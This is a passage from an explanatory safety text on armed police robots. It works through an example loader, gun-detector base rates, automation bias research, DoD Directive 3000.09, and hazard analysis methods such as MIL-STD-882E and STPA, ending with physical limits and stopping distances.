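| **Stop** | She may see raised hands that the software misses | Asking permission to stop wastes time | A needless stop usually costs little |

For the example loader, the department could let software detect people and stop the machine, because most needless stops cause only delay. Stopping while the loader is holding a car in the air could be dangerous, so the safe state has to depend on the task. Only a person should be able to restart the loader.

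An operator often cannot react quickly enough to veto a fast movement. If the loader's arm rises at 20 centimetres per second, it reaches the 30-centimetre lifting limit in 1.5 seconds. An operator who takes two seconds to react cannot prevent any of that lift. The operator should therefore start each movement and hold a switch down while it continues, and software should enforce the lifting limit.

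Authorising force should stay with a named officer who knows why the police are there. A related US Department of Homeland Security rule forbids its agencies to make arrests, searches or seizures solely on the output of AI. In 2026 the department allowed its chief AI officer to waive even prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because an officer who glances at an alarm and agrees with it has arguably added a human judgment, even if she has added no information.

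### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a patrol robot scans 10,000 people at a festival, of whom 50 are carrying guns. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of armed people. Its specificity is 98 per cent, meaning that it correctly passes 98 per cent of unarmed people. A salesman could fairly call this an accurate detector. On average, the results would be:

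| | Armed | Unarmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 47.5 | 199 | 246.5 |
| **Not flagged** | 2.5 | 9,751 | 9,753.5 |
| **Total** | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The detector flags about 247 people, and only about 19 per cent of them are armed (47.5 divided by 246.5). The crowd contains so many unarmed people that even a 2 per cent error rate produces 199 false alarms. Statisticians call the share of armed people in the crowd the base rate, and professionals as well as the public often forget it.

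The maker would have to raise the specificity to about 99.95 per cent to make 90 per cent of the flags correct. If a second detector with the same accuracy checked the flagged people, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 45 armed people and 4 unarmed ones would remain flagged. But a dark phone that looks like a gun on one camera will probably look like one on another, so the real gain would be smaller.

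The same detector is far more informative at a siege. If officers have good reason to think there is an even chance that a man is armed, a flag raises that chance to about 98 per cent. Without a flag, the chance is still about 5 per cent, which is too high for an officer to walk up to the car without cover. To judge an alarm, a department therefore has to know where the robot is working and whether the maker measured its accuracy through tinted glass and at night, as well as the accuracy figures themselves.

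A gun is also weak evidence of a threat, because many Americans may lawfully carry one. A detector that finds metal or recognises a pistol's outline completes the first step in the chain and a small part of the second.

In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crumpled crisp packet as a possible gun. The school district's safety staff reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the principal did not know this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed police then handcuffed the boy because the cancellation had not reached the people who were about to act. Cancelling an alarm on a robot should therefore also withdraw every request for force that relied on it.

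### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed in the late 2000s that engineers build the rules on using force into the robot. His "ethical governor" is a software filter between an armed robot's planning software and its weapon. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

When the planning software proposes lethal force, the governor first turns the sensor data into statements, such as "the target is a military vehicle" or "the target is near a hospital". It then compares these statements with two sets of rules. Prohibitions forbid certain attacks, such as those on protected buildings. Obligations come from the mission's orders and require attacks on particular kinds of target. The weapon stays locked unless at least one obligation applies and the attack breaks no prohibition. If the attack passes, the governor estimates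 the harm to civilians from different weapons and aiming points, and looks for a combination that achieves the military purpose with acceptable harm. If it finds none, it blocks the attack. In one of Arkin's simulations, an unmanned aircraft did not fire on a gathering of enemy fighters because they were standing in a cemetery.

Arkin wanted to prevent the crimes that soldiers commit out of fear, anger or revenge. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot would not seek revenge for a friend's death, and it can wait for a clearer view before using force.

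Such a filter could enforce some of the loader's rules. A simple runtime monitor can block gas whenever the arm is holding a car, without any ethical reasoning. The rule on reasons is much harder to enforce, because the filter would have to determine that the man is about to kill someone. If the vision software mistakes a phone for a gun, the governor will act on that error even if its rules are correct.

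Peter Asaro's objection goes beyond sensor errors. He argues that people wrote the legal tests of necessity and proportionality for other people to interpret, and that a list of conditions cannot replace that interpretation. To judge necessity, an officer must decide whether a gentler method would work, which means predicting how a particular man would respond to waiting or to a call from his sister. Judging proportionality means deciding whether the harm is worth causing, and the law has no common unit for comparing a broken spine with a risk to bystanders. Even establishing the facts takes social understanding, because a man who reaches toward the glovebox may be going for a gun or for the papers an officer has just asked to see.

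He also holds that a person has a right not to be killed unless a human has considered whether to kill that person. Even a perfectly accurate machine would violate this right, so better software could not answer this objection, though it could weaken the one about understanding. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths will reject the right and may prefer the machine.

Arkin replies that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who often fail these tests themselves. In his view, a robot doesn't need to be perfect if it makes fewer unlawful attacks than a person would in the same place. He proposed confining such robots to narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until researchers could show that the robots met this standard. His answer on accuracy is reasonable, but it requires measuring how robots behave, and a simulation of a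 cemetery does not measure how a robot would treat frightened civilians. The standard is also harder to meet in policing, because the police have to judge what an individual is doing and is about to do.

Some of the social understanding Asaro thought missing has since appeared in software. Strachan and colleagues (2024) used written tests to check whether language models and 1,907 people could infer what others believed and intended. GPT-4 matched or beat the people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it tended not to commit to a conclusion when the story left some doubt.

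Models did worse on moving scenes. Garcia and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate social features of three-second videos, such as whether two people were interacting, and compared their ratings with the outputs of more than 350 AI models. No model matched all the human ratings. In another test, MMToM-QA (2024), people correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about the goals and beliefs of a person moving around a home, while GPT-4V, which could process images, correctly answered 44 per cent.

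These models are old, and current ones would probably do considerably better. Asaro's claim about understanding is therefore weaker than it was in 2016, at least as a prediction about what software can do. But the people in these tests had no reason to deceive anyone. A gunman may pretend to surrender, and test designers rarely have accurate records of what such people intended.

Using software to warn against force would be safer than letting it authorise force. If a model reports a small hand at the rear window, the operator should stop and look. A false warning will usually cause a delay, which could still be serious if the man is about to drive at someone. A commander therefore needs a way to override the warning and must record why. Used this way, Arkin's filter only checks the officer's decision to use force.

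### People who supervise machines

Giving a person the final say helps only if she notices when the machine is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with 80 students in a simulated flight task. All had gauges that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

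Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to a force decision. They first showed more than 500 people pictures of civilian victims so that they would take the task seriously. They then briefly showed them images marked as enemies or civilians, and asked each person to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed most of their decisions, and accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. No one was killed and the participants were not trained officers, but an officer looking at a blurred figure on a small screen is in a similar position.

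Training may not steadily improve people's judgement of when to rely on AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the advice, those with a little relied on it too much, and those with the most came closer to relying on it the right amount. A one-day familiarisation course could plausibly give police operators just enough experience to trust the system too much, so instructors should show them the system failing.

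How software presents its advice also matters. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had people pick the most dangerous enemy target and match a friendly unit to it, with help from automation that was right most of the time. When the automation failed, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. For the loader, a display that reads "object in right hand, type uncertain" would be safer than one that reads "armed, lift recommended". The department could also make the operator enter her own judgment before she sees the software's advice.

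Short deadlines make all this worse. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Another Patriot unit killed a US Navy pilot less than two weeks later. A Defense Science Board task force found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The crews were formally in the loop, but they had only seconds to overrule the system and little independent information on which to base that decision.

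A robot operator also has a narrow view. Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) watched five operators use small robots during a 16-hour search-and-rescue exercise. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it, and had trouble relating the robot's camera picture to the rest of the site. In a companion study, two people looking at the picture together found victims far more often than one person alone. The loader's crew should therefore include a second officer who watches the cameras, has her own stop button and does not drive. She should not see the software's labels, because they may lead her to repeat the software's mistakes.

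### Does distance restrain an operator?

Supporters of police robots claim that distance lets an officer hold fire, while critics claim it makes force easier to use. No one has tested either claim in a controlled trial of police robots, so the evidence comes from related cases.

Distance gives an officer more time, which improves decisions. Payne (2001) showed people a Black or white face and then a gun or a tool. They rarely misidentified the object when they had no deadline, but when they had half a second to answer, they mistook tools for guns more often, especially after a Black face. Engel and colleagues (2022) studied training that taught police in Louisville, Kentucky, to use distance and cover to slow an encounter down. The training was associated with 28 per cent fewer uses of force and 26 per cent fewer injuries to members of the public. The officers learned other methods of de-escalation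 too, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from distance.

Older evidence that distance makes harm easier comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered people to give what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65 per cent of participants went to the maximum shock. This fell to 40 per cent when the victim was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when participants had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Participants obeyed less when the experimenter was farther away, and only about a fifth obeyed him fully over the telephone. Critics have since questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real. If the pattern holds, a police command post combines the two conditions that made participants more likely to obey, because the operator sits far from the suspect and next to her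 commander.

Rutchick and colleagues (2017) asked people to put what they thought were live ladybirds into a killing machine, and those who operated it remotely put in more. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, and found similar rates of mental health diagnoses after adjusting for other differences. Remote killing therefore does not seem to leave people indifferent, but their distress afterwards is poor evidence that they showed restraint when deciding to use force.

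The most useful police comparison may be the Taser, which also lets an officer act from further away. Ba and Grogger (2018) studied Chicago's 2010 decision to issue Tasers to patrol officers. Taser use rose sharply and at first replaced little other force. Injuries to officers fell, but the researchers found no reduction in firearm use. A department that buys the loader to replace gunfire could similarly end up adding a new kind of force to calls that would otherwise have ended without any.

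Distance probably helps when commanders use the extra time to wait and talk, and does harm when the robot makes them more willing to choose an option they would otherwise avoid. The department can influence which happens by requiring the commander to say what would go wrong if the police waited another ten minutes, and by letting the operator refuse an order without penalty.

### Directive 3000.09

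The US Department of Defense's main policy on dividing force decisions between people and machines is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It also covers autonomous functions on armed vehicles that people drive remotely. The directive does not bind police departments, but its definitions are a useful starting point.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If the army owned the example loader, the upgrade that lets it drive itself to a marked point would not make it an autonomous weapon. Software that chose an occupied car and pinned it against a wall could make it one, even if an officer had pressed "start" that morning.

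Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the level depends on the weapon and the setting, and that human judgment does not necessarily mean manual control. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets.

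Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can engage targets without an operator's approval, and it provides a process for approving such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

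In the senior review, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander has set, and will stop or ask the operator for instructions if it cannot. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. Congress has legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal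 Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is, because Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There is some evidence on how closely military teams follow a softer policy, the Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office in charge of the guidelines had filled only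 three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

As far as the public record shows, the edition of the directive in force in early December 2026 was the one that took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing the original of November 2012. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new edition within 90 days, and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order did not itself cancel the 2023 edition, and no replacement had publicly appeared three months after the 3 September deadline.

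The Pentagon kept building the forces that the new edition would govern. A 30 November memo set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the new edition would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis for the rewrite. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the phrase about human judgment is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's defence bill would put the phrase into law. This would make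 the phrase harder to delete but would not clarify its meaning.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other machines to attack them. They reason that such software increasingly makes the decision to strike, while officials still think of the weapon as the drone that carries out the strike. The House Armed Services Committee's bill would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

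Police have the same gap on a smaller scale. If a city's camera network flags a car as a gunman's and sends the loader's operator to block it, the most important judgment comes from software that isn't on the loader. The department's rules have to cover that software too, and before the loader touches the car, the operator needs to know what evidence the software used.

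## Finding the hazards before the robot is built or bought

A hazard analysis lists the ways a robot could hurt someone and what would prevent each one. A police department benefits most from this analysis before it orders the robot, when it can still refuse a lifting claw or insist on a better valve. After delivery, it may be able to change little except warnings and training.

### The force needed to overturn a car

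The department's rules forbid the operator from rolling an occupied car. She could still do it by mistake, or roll a car that only looks empty, so an analyst needs to know how much force is needed to roll one. Suppose the 1,800-kilogram car has its left and right wheels 1.6 metres apart, and its centre of mass is midway between them and 0.6 metres above the road.

The car weighs about 17,700 newtons. Lifting one side at the wheels takes half of that, or about 8,800 newtons, because the wheels on the other side carry the rest.

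As the car turns about the wheels still on the road, its centre of mass swings upward along an arc with a radius of √(0.8² + 0.6²), or 1.0 metre. The car balances when its centre of mass is directly above those wheels, 1.0 metre high and 0.4 metres above where it started. Raising 17,700 newtons by 0.4 metres takes about 7 kilojoules, and the loader has nearly three times that much kinetic energy at full speed. The car has to rotate through 90° − arctan(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or 53 degrees, to reach the balance point, after which it falls onto its side on its own. A real car would probably tip a little earlier, because its suspension lets the body sag toward the low side.

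The force on the arm shrinks during the lift. If the arm keeps pushing straight up at the wheels, it needs 5.0 kilonewtons at 30 degrees, 2.2 at 45 degrees and 0.9 at 50 degrees. A load sensor would show less than 100 kilograms just before the car went over. A programmer might reasonably treat a light load as a sign that the car is back on the ground. The software would then let the operator pull the arm away from a car tilted at 50 degrees, and the car could drop onto someone climbing out.

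A sideways push can also overturn a car. On dry asphalt, tyres typically resist sliding with a force of about 0.8 times the weight on them, so a push at bumper height makes the car slide, and only a push more than about a metre above the road tips it. But if the tyres meet a kerb, they can no longer slide, and a lower push may overturn the car even if the operator only means to move it aside.

### Why weak motors cannot be the protection

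Some factory robots work beside people without a fence, and engineers protect those people partly by limiting how hard the robot can press. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for each part of the body in the specification ISO/TS 15066. They include 140 newtons on the chest, 110 on the abdomen and 65 on the face, according to the table reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

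ISO moved this material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents and found that the values had not changed. The values now appear in an informative annex, which offers guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires engineers to measure contact forces. The limits are pain thresholds, so a slightly greater force will not necessarily injure anyone.

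Lifting one side of the car takes about 63 times the force that the chest limit allows. A loader kept within that limit could lift only 14 kilograms, so it would be useless for moving cars or breaking walls.

The specification also has a formula for the fastest speed at which a robot may touch someone:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

Here F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass μ combines the effective masses of the person and the robot: 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot). For a chest, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's effective mass is 40 kilograms. With a 4,500-kilogram loader, μ is 39.6 kilograms and the speed is 0.14 metres per second, about a twentieth of the loader's top speed. ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice the force, and therefore about twice the speed, in a brief blow from which the person can recoil, but not when the robot pins the person against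 something, as the loader easily could.

A lighter loader would barely help, because μ depends almost entirely on the person's mass. Halving the loader's weight changes μ by less than 1 per cent. Protection therefore has to come from keeping people out of reach, driving slowly near them and limiting what the arm can do.

A maker could not claim that the loader complies with ISO 10218 anyway, because the part of the standard that covers complete robot installations excludes law enforcement, military use and lifting people (ISO, 2025). The introduction describes workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults. That setting is very different from one where the loader may encounter a child in a parked car.

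### Grading hazards by severity and likelihood

The American armed forces grade hazards with a table in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). An analyst chooses a severity and a likelihood for each possible accident, and the table combines them into a level of risk. The department issued a change to the standard in September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, so a buyer should check the grades against the current text. The 2012 table is as follows:

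| Likelihood over the machine's life | Catastrophic (could kill or permanently disable) | Critical (could cause permanent partial disability) | Marginal (could cost a day's work or more) | Negligible (less than a day's work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent:** likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable:** will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional:** likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
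| **Remote:** unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable:** so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The severity categories also cover environmental damage and financial loss.

Suppose a hydraulic hose on the example loader could burst and drop a raised car. The accident could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. If hoses on similar loaders tend to burst at some point in their service lives, the likelihood is occasional and the risk is high. The maker could fit a valve that traps the oil in the cylinder when a hose bursts, which might lower the likelihood to remote and the risk to serious. No valve could bring the risk below medium, because a dropped car could still kill someone. The department can remove the hazard only by buying a loader that cannot lift cars.

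The Department of Defense standard ranks remedies from best to worst: designing out the hazard, reducing it through design, adding protective devices such as the valve, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could kill or maim. The safeguards that the San Diego Police Department published for its TAC-CAT are of this weakest kind, requiring a supervisor to approve each use and allowing only trained officers to operate the machine. They appear in a surveillance report, so its attention to privacy is understandable, but its sections on impact and safeguards do not discuss crushing, fire or collapsing walls.

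Likelihood is much harder to grade than severity. If each callout of the loader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally killing a bystander, the chance of at least one death over 300 callouts is about 3 per cent. In the standard's example figures, "remote" covers only chances below 1 in 1,000, so 3 per cent belongs higher up the table, where the risk is high. But the standard's wording for "remote", "unlikely but possible", also seems to describe a 3 per cent chance well, and analysts who relied on it would grade the risk as only serious. They need to define the likelihood terms in numbers before they grade anything.

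Estimated failure rates may also be wrong. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose maker expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Nobody has published failure rates for police loaders, so a department would be estimating them from construction machines that work under different conditions.

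### Looking for unsafe commands

The table grades only hazards that somebody has already listed. A team that makes its list by asking how each part could break will find a burst hose. But it may overlook software that classifies a nearly overturned car as being on the ground, because the sensor and the software are both working as specified.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such hazards. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the problem with a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment, although its protective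 software had done what its designers intended.

STPA has four steps. For the example loader, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The team names what it wants to prevent, such as a death or an unjustified use of force, and the hazards that could lead to it, such as a raised car above a person.
2. **Control structure.** The team draws who commands what and what information comes back. The commander instructs the operator, her controller sends a radio signal, and the loader's computer moves the arm. Pictures return through the cameras.
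3. **Unsafe commands.** The team examines every command for situations in which giving it, or failing to give it, would create a hazard.
4. **Causes.** The team works out why someone might give the unsafe command, and why the machine might not carry out a safe one.

The drawing can include people far from the scene. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), which applies STPA to remotely operated surgical robots, describes control loops that include management and regulators. For the loader, the department's training unit belongs in the drawing because it decides what operators practise.

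The third step is easiest to see with a command that sounds harmless, such as lowering a raised car. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) sets out four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and lowering the car can go wrong in all of them:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| **Missing** | The car is slipping off the claw, but the operator leaves it in the air |
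| **Given in the wrong situation** | She lowers the car while a passenger's legs are under it |
| **Too early, too late or out of order** | She reverses the loader before she has lowered the car |
| **Too long or too short** | She stops with the wheels 5 centimetres up, and the ambulance crew assumes that the car is down |

The team then looks for causes. The operator might lower the car onto the passenger's legs because no camera covers the far side, or because an officer who said "clear" was talking about the near side. The video she sees may also be delayed. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) uses the term "glass latency" for the time a picture takes to travel from the vehicle's camera to the operator's screen. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a loader at full speed is 0.9 metres ahead of where she sees it.

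A safe command can also fail to reach the arm, for example if the radio link drops just as the operator orders the car lowered. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that braking as soon as the connection is lost is a simple but unsafe fallback for a remotely driven car. Freezing the loader's arm over a person could be just as unsafe.

Each finding should become a requirement. Here, nobody may lower a car until an officer who can see beneath it has confirmed that the space is clear. If officers have to stay behind cover, the loader needs cameras that show both sides of the car, and the department can write them into the purchase contract. Berger's *STPA Guide* uses an autonomous work machine as its worked example, so it is a convenient template for analyzing the loader's self-driving upgrade.

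Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and the handbook's introduction refers readers to workshop presentations without giving the results. The claim about unsafe commands is convincing even without those results, because an analysis that lists only component failures will miss accidents in which no component failed.

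STPA does not estimate how often a part will fail, such as a hose bursting. It can identify hundreds of unsafe commands for a machine this complicated, and a department that can afford only five changes has to choose among them. The military table helps with that choice and also requires a named official to accept the remaining risk.

The two methods also treat deliberate harm differently. The Department of Defense standard defines a mishap, its word for an accident, mainly as an event that causes unintentional harm. If the police mistake a man for the gunman and the operator deliberately lifts his car, the standard's table has no obvious place for the man's injuries. An STPA team can include them from the start by naming unjustified force as a loss. The police department should therefore use STPA to build the list, use the table to rank the accidents on it, and judge deliberate force against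 its own use-of-force rules.

### Ten hazards of the example loader

The loader can cause harm without malfunctioning if it follows a bad rule, such as one that permits the same amount of gas in a bathroom as in a hall. People may also react to it in dangerous ways. A driver may panic and accelerate, a neighbour may run behind the car to hide, or a gunman may shoot at the loader and hit someone in the next house.

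Each source of hazard needs its own remedy. Engineers can fix a valve, but only the department's policy writers can fix the rule about gas. People's reactions call for planning by negotiators and for clearing the area first. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the same test works for reactions. After a man in Lubbock threw a sheet over a police robot, any department should expect someone to try to blind a robot's cameras. Planned attacks on the radio link or the software need a separate analysis.

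The table gives one plausible cause for each hazard, though most have several.

| Hazard | Cause | Possible harm | Main control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unseen passenger** | Policy lets the operator lift when the cameras show nobody | The lift throws a child across the car | Treat the car as occupied until an officer has seen every seat and footwell | Bad rule |
| **Person behind the car** | A neighbour hides there from the loader | The car rolls onto him | Clear the street and watch the far side throughout | Reaction |
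| **Battery fire** | Policy allows lifting from beneath, and the claw pierces an electric car's battery | Burns and toxic smoke, sometimes hours later | Identify the model, lift only at the maker's jacking points and have a fire crew waiting | Bad rule |
| **Fuel leak** | The driver accelerates against the claw and tears a fuel line | Fire around people who cannot get out | Keep the claw away from fuel lines and one door clear | Reaction |
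| **Gas in a closed room** | The permitted dose suits a much larger space | Suffocation | Set the dose by room volume and check that people can leave | Bad rule |
| **Wall collapse** | Policy lets the crew breach a wall without checking what it supports | The floor above falls on people inside | Use a door or window, or get a structural engineer's advice | Bad rule |
| **Lost video** | A camera freezes on its last picture | The operator drives into someone she cannot see | Show the age of the picture and stop the tracks when it is too old | Malfunction |
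| **Wrong target** | A number-plate reader misreads one character | Police pin an innocent family's car | Have an officer check the plate and the driver independently | Malfunction |
| **Operator confusion** | The self-driving software hands back control without a clear signal | The loader keeps moving while the operator waits for the software to stop it | Stop before every handover and make the operator accept control | Bad rule |
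| **Robot falling** | A track comes off on a ramp while the arm is raised | The loader topples onto someone | Carry the arm low and keep everyone off the downhill side | Malfunction |

Some controls create new hazards. A fire crew close enough to put out a battery fire may be within range of the gunman, and a loader that stops when its video is out of date could block someone's escape route. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis after adding the controls and before any software upgrade.

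### Setting an acceptable risk

The Department of Defense standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the responsible official will accept without further measures. This establishes who decides, but not how much risk is too much. For serious and high risks, a representative of the command responsible for the exposed people must also agree, which gives soldiers some protection. But a man in a parked car, his daughter and their neighbours belong to no police command, so nobody in the process represents them.

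Public consultation is a weak substitute for their consent. The San Diego Police Department presented the TAC-CAT at meetings in all nine council districts on 4 December 2025. Three people came in total, and none commented.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. It regarded a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

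The stricter limit for the public is a sensible starting point for bystanders, but a yearly limit fits the loader badly because a resident may be near it for only one hour in her life. The military table has a similar weakness, because it grades accidents over the machine's life. A loader that goes out once a year gets a better grade than one that goes out every week, although each puts the person beside it in the same danger. The department should also set a limit for each callout.

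It should then compare the danger to each group with and without the loader. In an invented example, residents leaving the building face a 1 in 100 chance that the gunman will hit one of them with his car if the police block it with patrol cars alone. Blocking it with the loader cuts this to 1 in 1,000 but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that the loader hits one of them. The total risk to the residents is then about one-ninth of what it was, so they would have good reason to agree to the loader if anyone could ask them.

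A lift might make the residents safer still, but expose the man's daughter to an added 1 in 200 chance of serious injury. If the department added everyone's risks together, the total could be lower with the lift, because there are many residents and only one girl. She threatens nobody and gains little from the lift. A fairer default is to reject any plan that leaves such a person in more danger than she would face without the robot.

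The gunman hasn't consented either. His conduct may justify deliberate force under the department's rules, but it doesn't make an accident such as a burst hose any more acceptable, so the department should count accidental harm to him the same way as harm to anyone else. The limit for workers is reasonable for officers because they have accepted a dangerous job, provided that the department has told them what the analysis found.

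Someone outside the police, such as a civilian oversight board, should agree to these limits before the purchase. The board should also ask how the department obtained its estimates. Even after 300 callouts without a death, the department could be 95 per cent confident only that the risk was below about 1 in 100 per callout, which is a hundred times the figure in the earlier example. If the department cannot support a better estimate for lifting cars, it can order the loader without the claw and limit the arm so that it cannot lift a car.

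## Building in physical limits and safe stops

Leaving out a dangerous capability, such as the loader's claw, is the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on a part working or a person remembering a rule. But the department may want the claw, perhaps to free someone trapped under a car, and would then have to rely on protections that can fail.

### From steel stops to warning labels

Mechanical limits come next in strength. A relief valve sends hydraulic oil back to the tank when the pressure exceeds a set level, so the arm cannot lift more than, for example, 1,200 kilograms, whatever command the software sends. A steel stop can keep the arm from rising too high, and a restrictor in the oil line to the tracks can cap the speed at 2 metres per second. These parts wear out and mechanics can set them wrongly, but a software fault cannot change them.

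Mechanical limits are also crude. The relief valve would not stop the loader from rolling a car over, because the car puts less weight on the arm as it tips. A steel stop at 30 centimetres would prevent this, but it would also keep the arm from reaching a window. A removable pin allows both uses if the crew remembers to fit it before setting out.

A separate safety circuit can apply limits more selectively. It has its own sensors, wiring and small computer, so it can still brake the tracks or close a valve when the main computer has failed. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) lists emergency stop buttons and controllers independent of the machine's own control system as examples. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety circuit on board Digit, the company's humanoid robot, that was designed to intervene if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. On the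 loader, the circuit could stop the arm at 30 centimetres only when the claw is carrying a load.

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately built checker that blocks or overrides commands that break a fixed limit. It can apply rules that combine several readings, such as the loader's speed and the distance to the nearest person. But it depends on more sensors and code than a circuit that reads one switch, so it can fail in more ways.

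Warnings and training are the weakest safeguards. A reversing alarm protects only people who hear it and can get out of the way, and a well-trained operator still makes mistakes after eight hours at a siege. The department needs both anyway, because only a person can notice that someone is trying to surrender.

The department can use several protections against the same accident, but the extra protections help only if they fail for different reasons. If the monitor and the safety circuit read the same height sensor, one bent bracket makes both fail.

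### How far away people must stay

Suppose the loader is driving at 2 metres per second, and 0.7 seconds pass between someone coming into a sensor's view and the brakes taking hold. The loader covers 1.4 metres in that time. Braking at 2 metres per second squared then takes one second and another metre:

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a = (2 × 0.7) + (2² ÷ 4) = 2.4 metres

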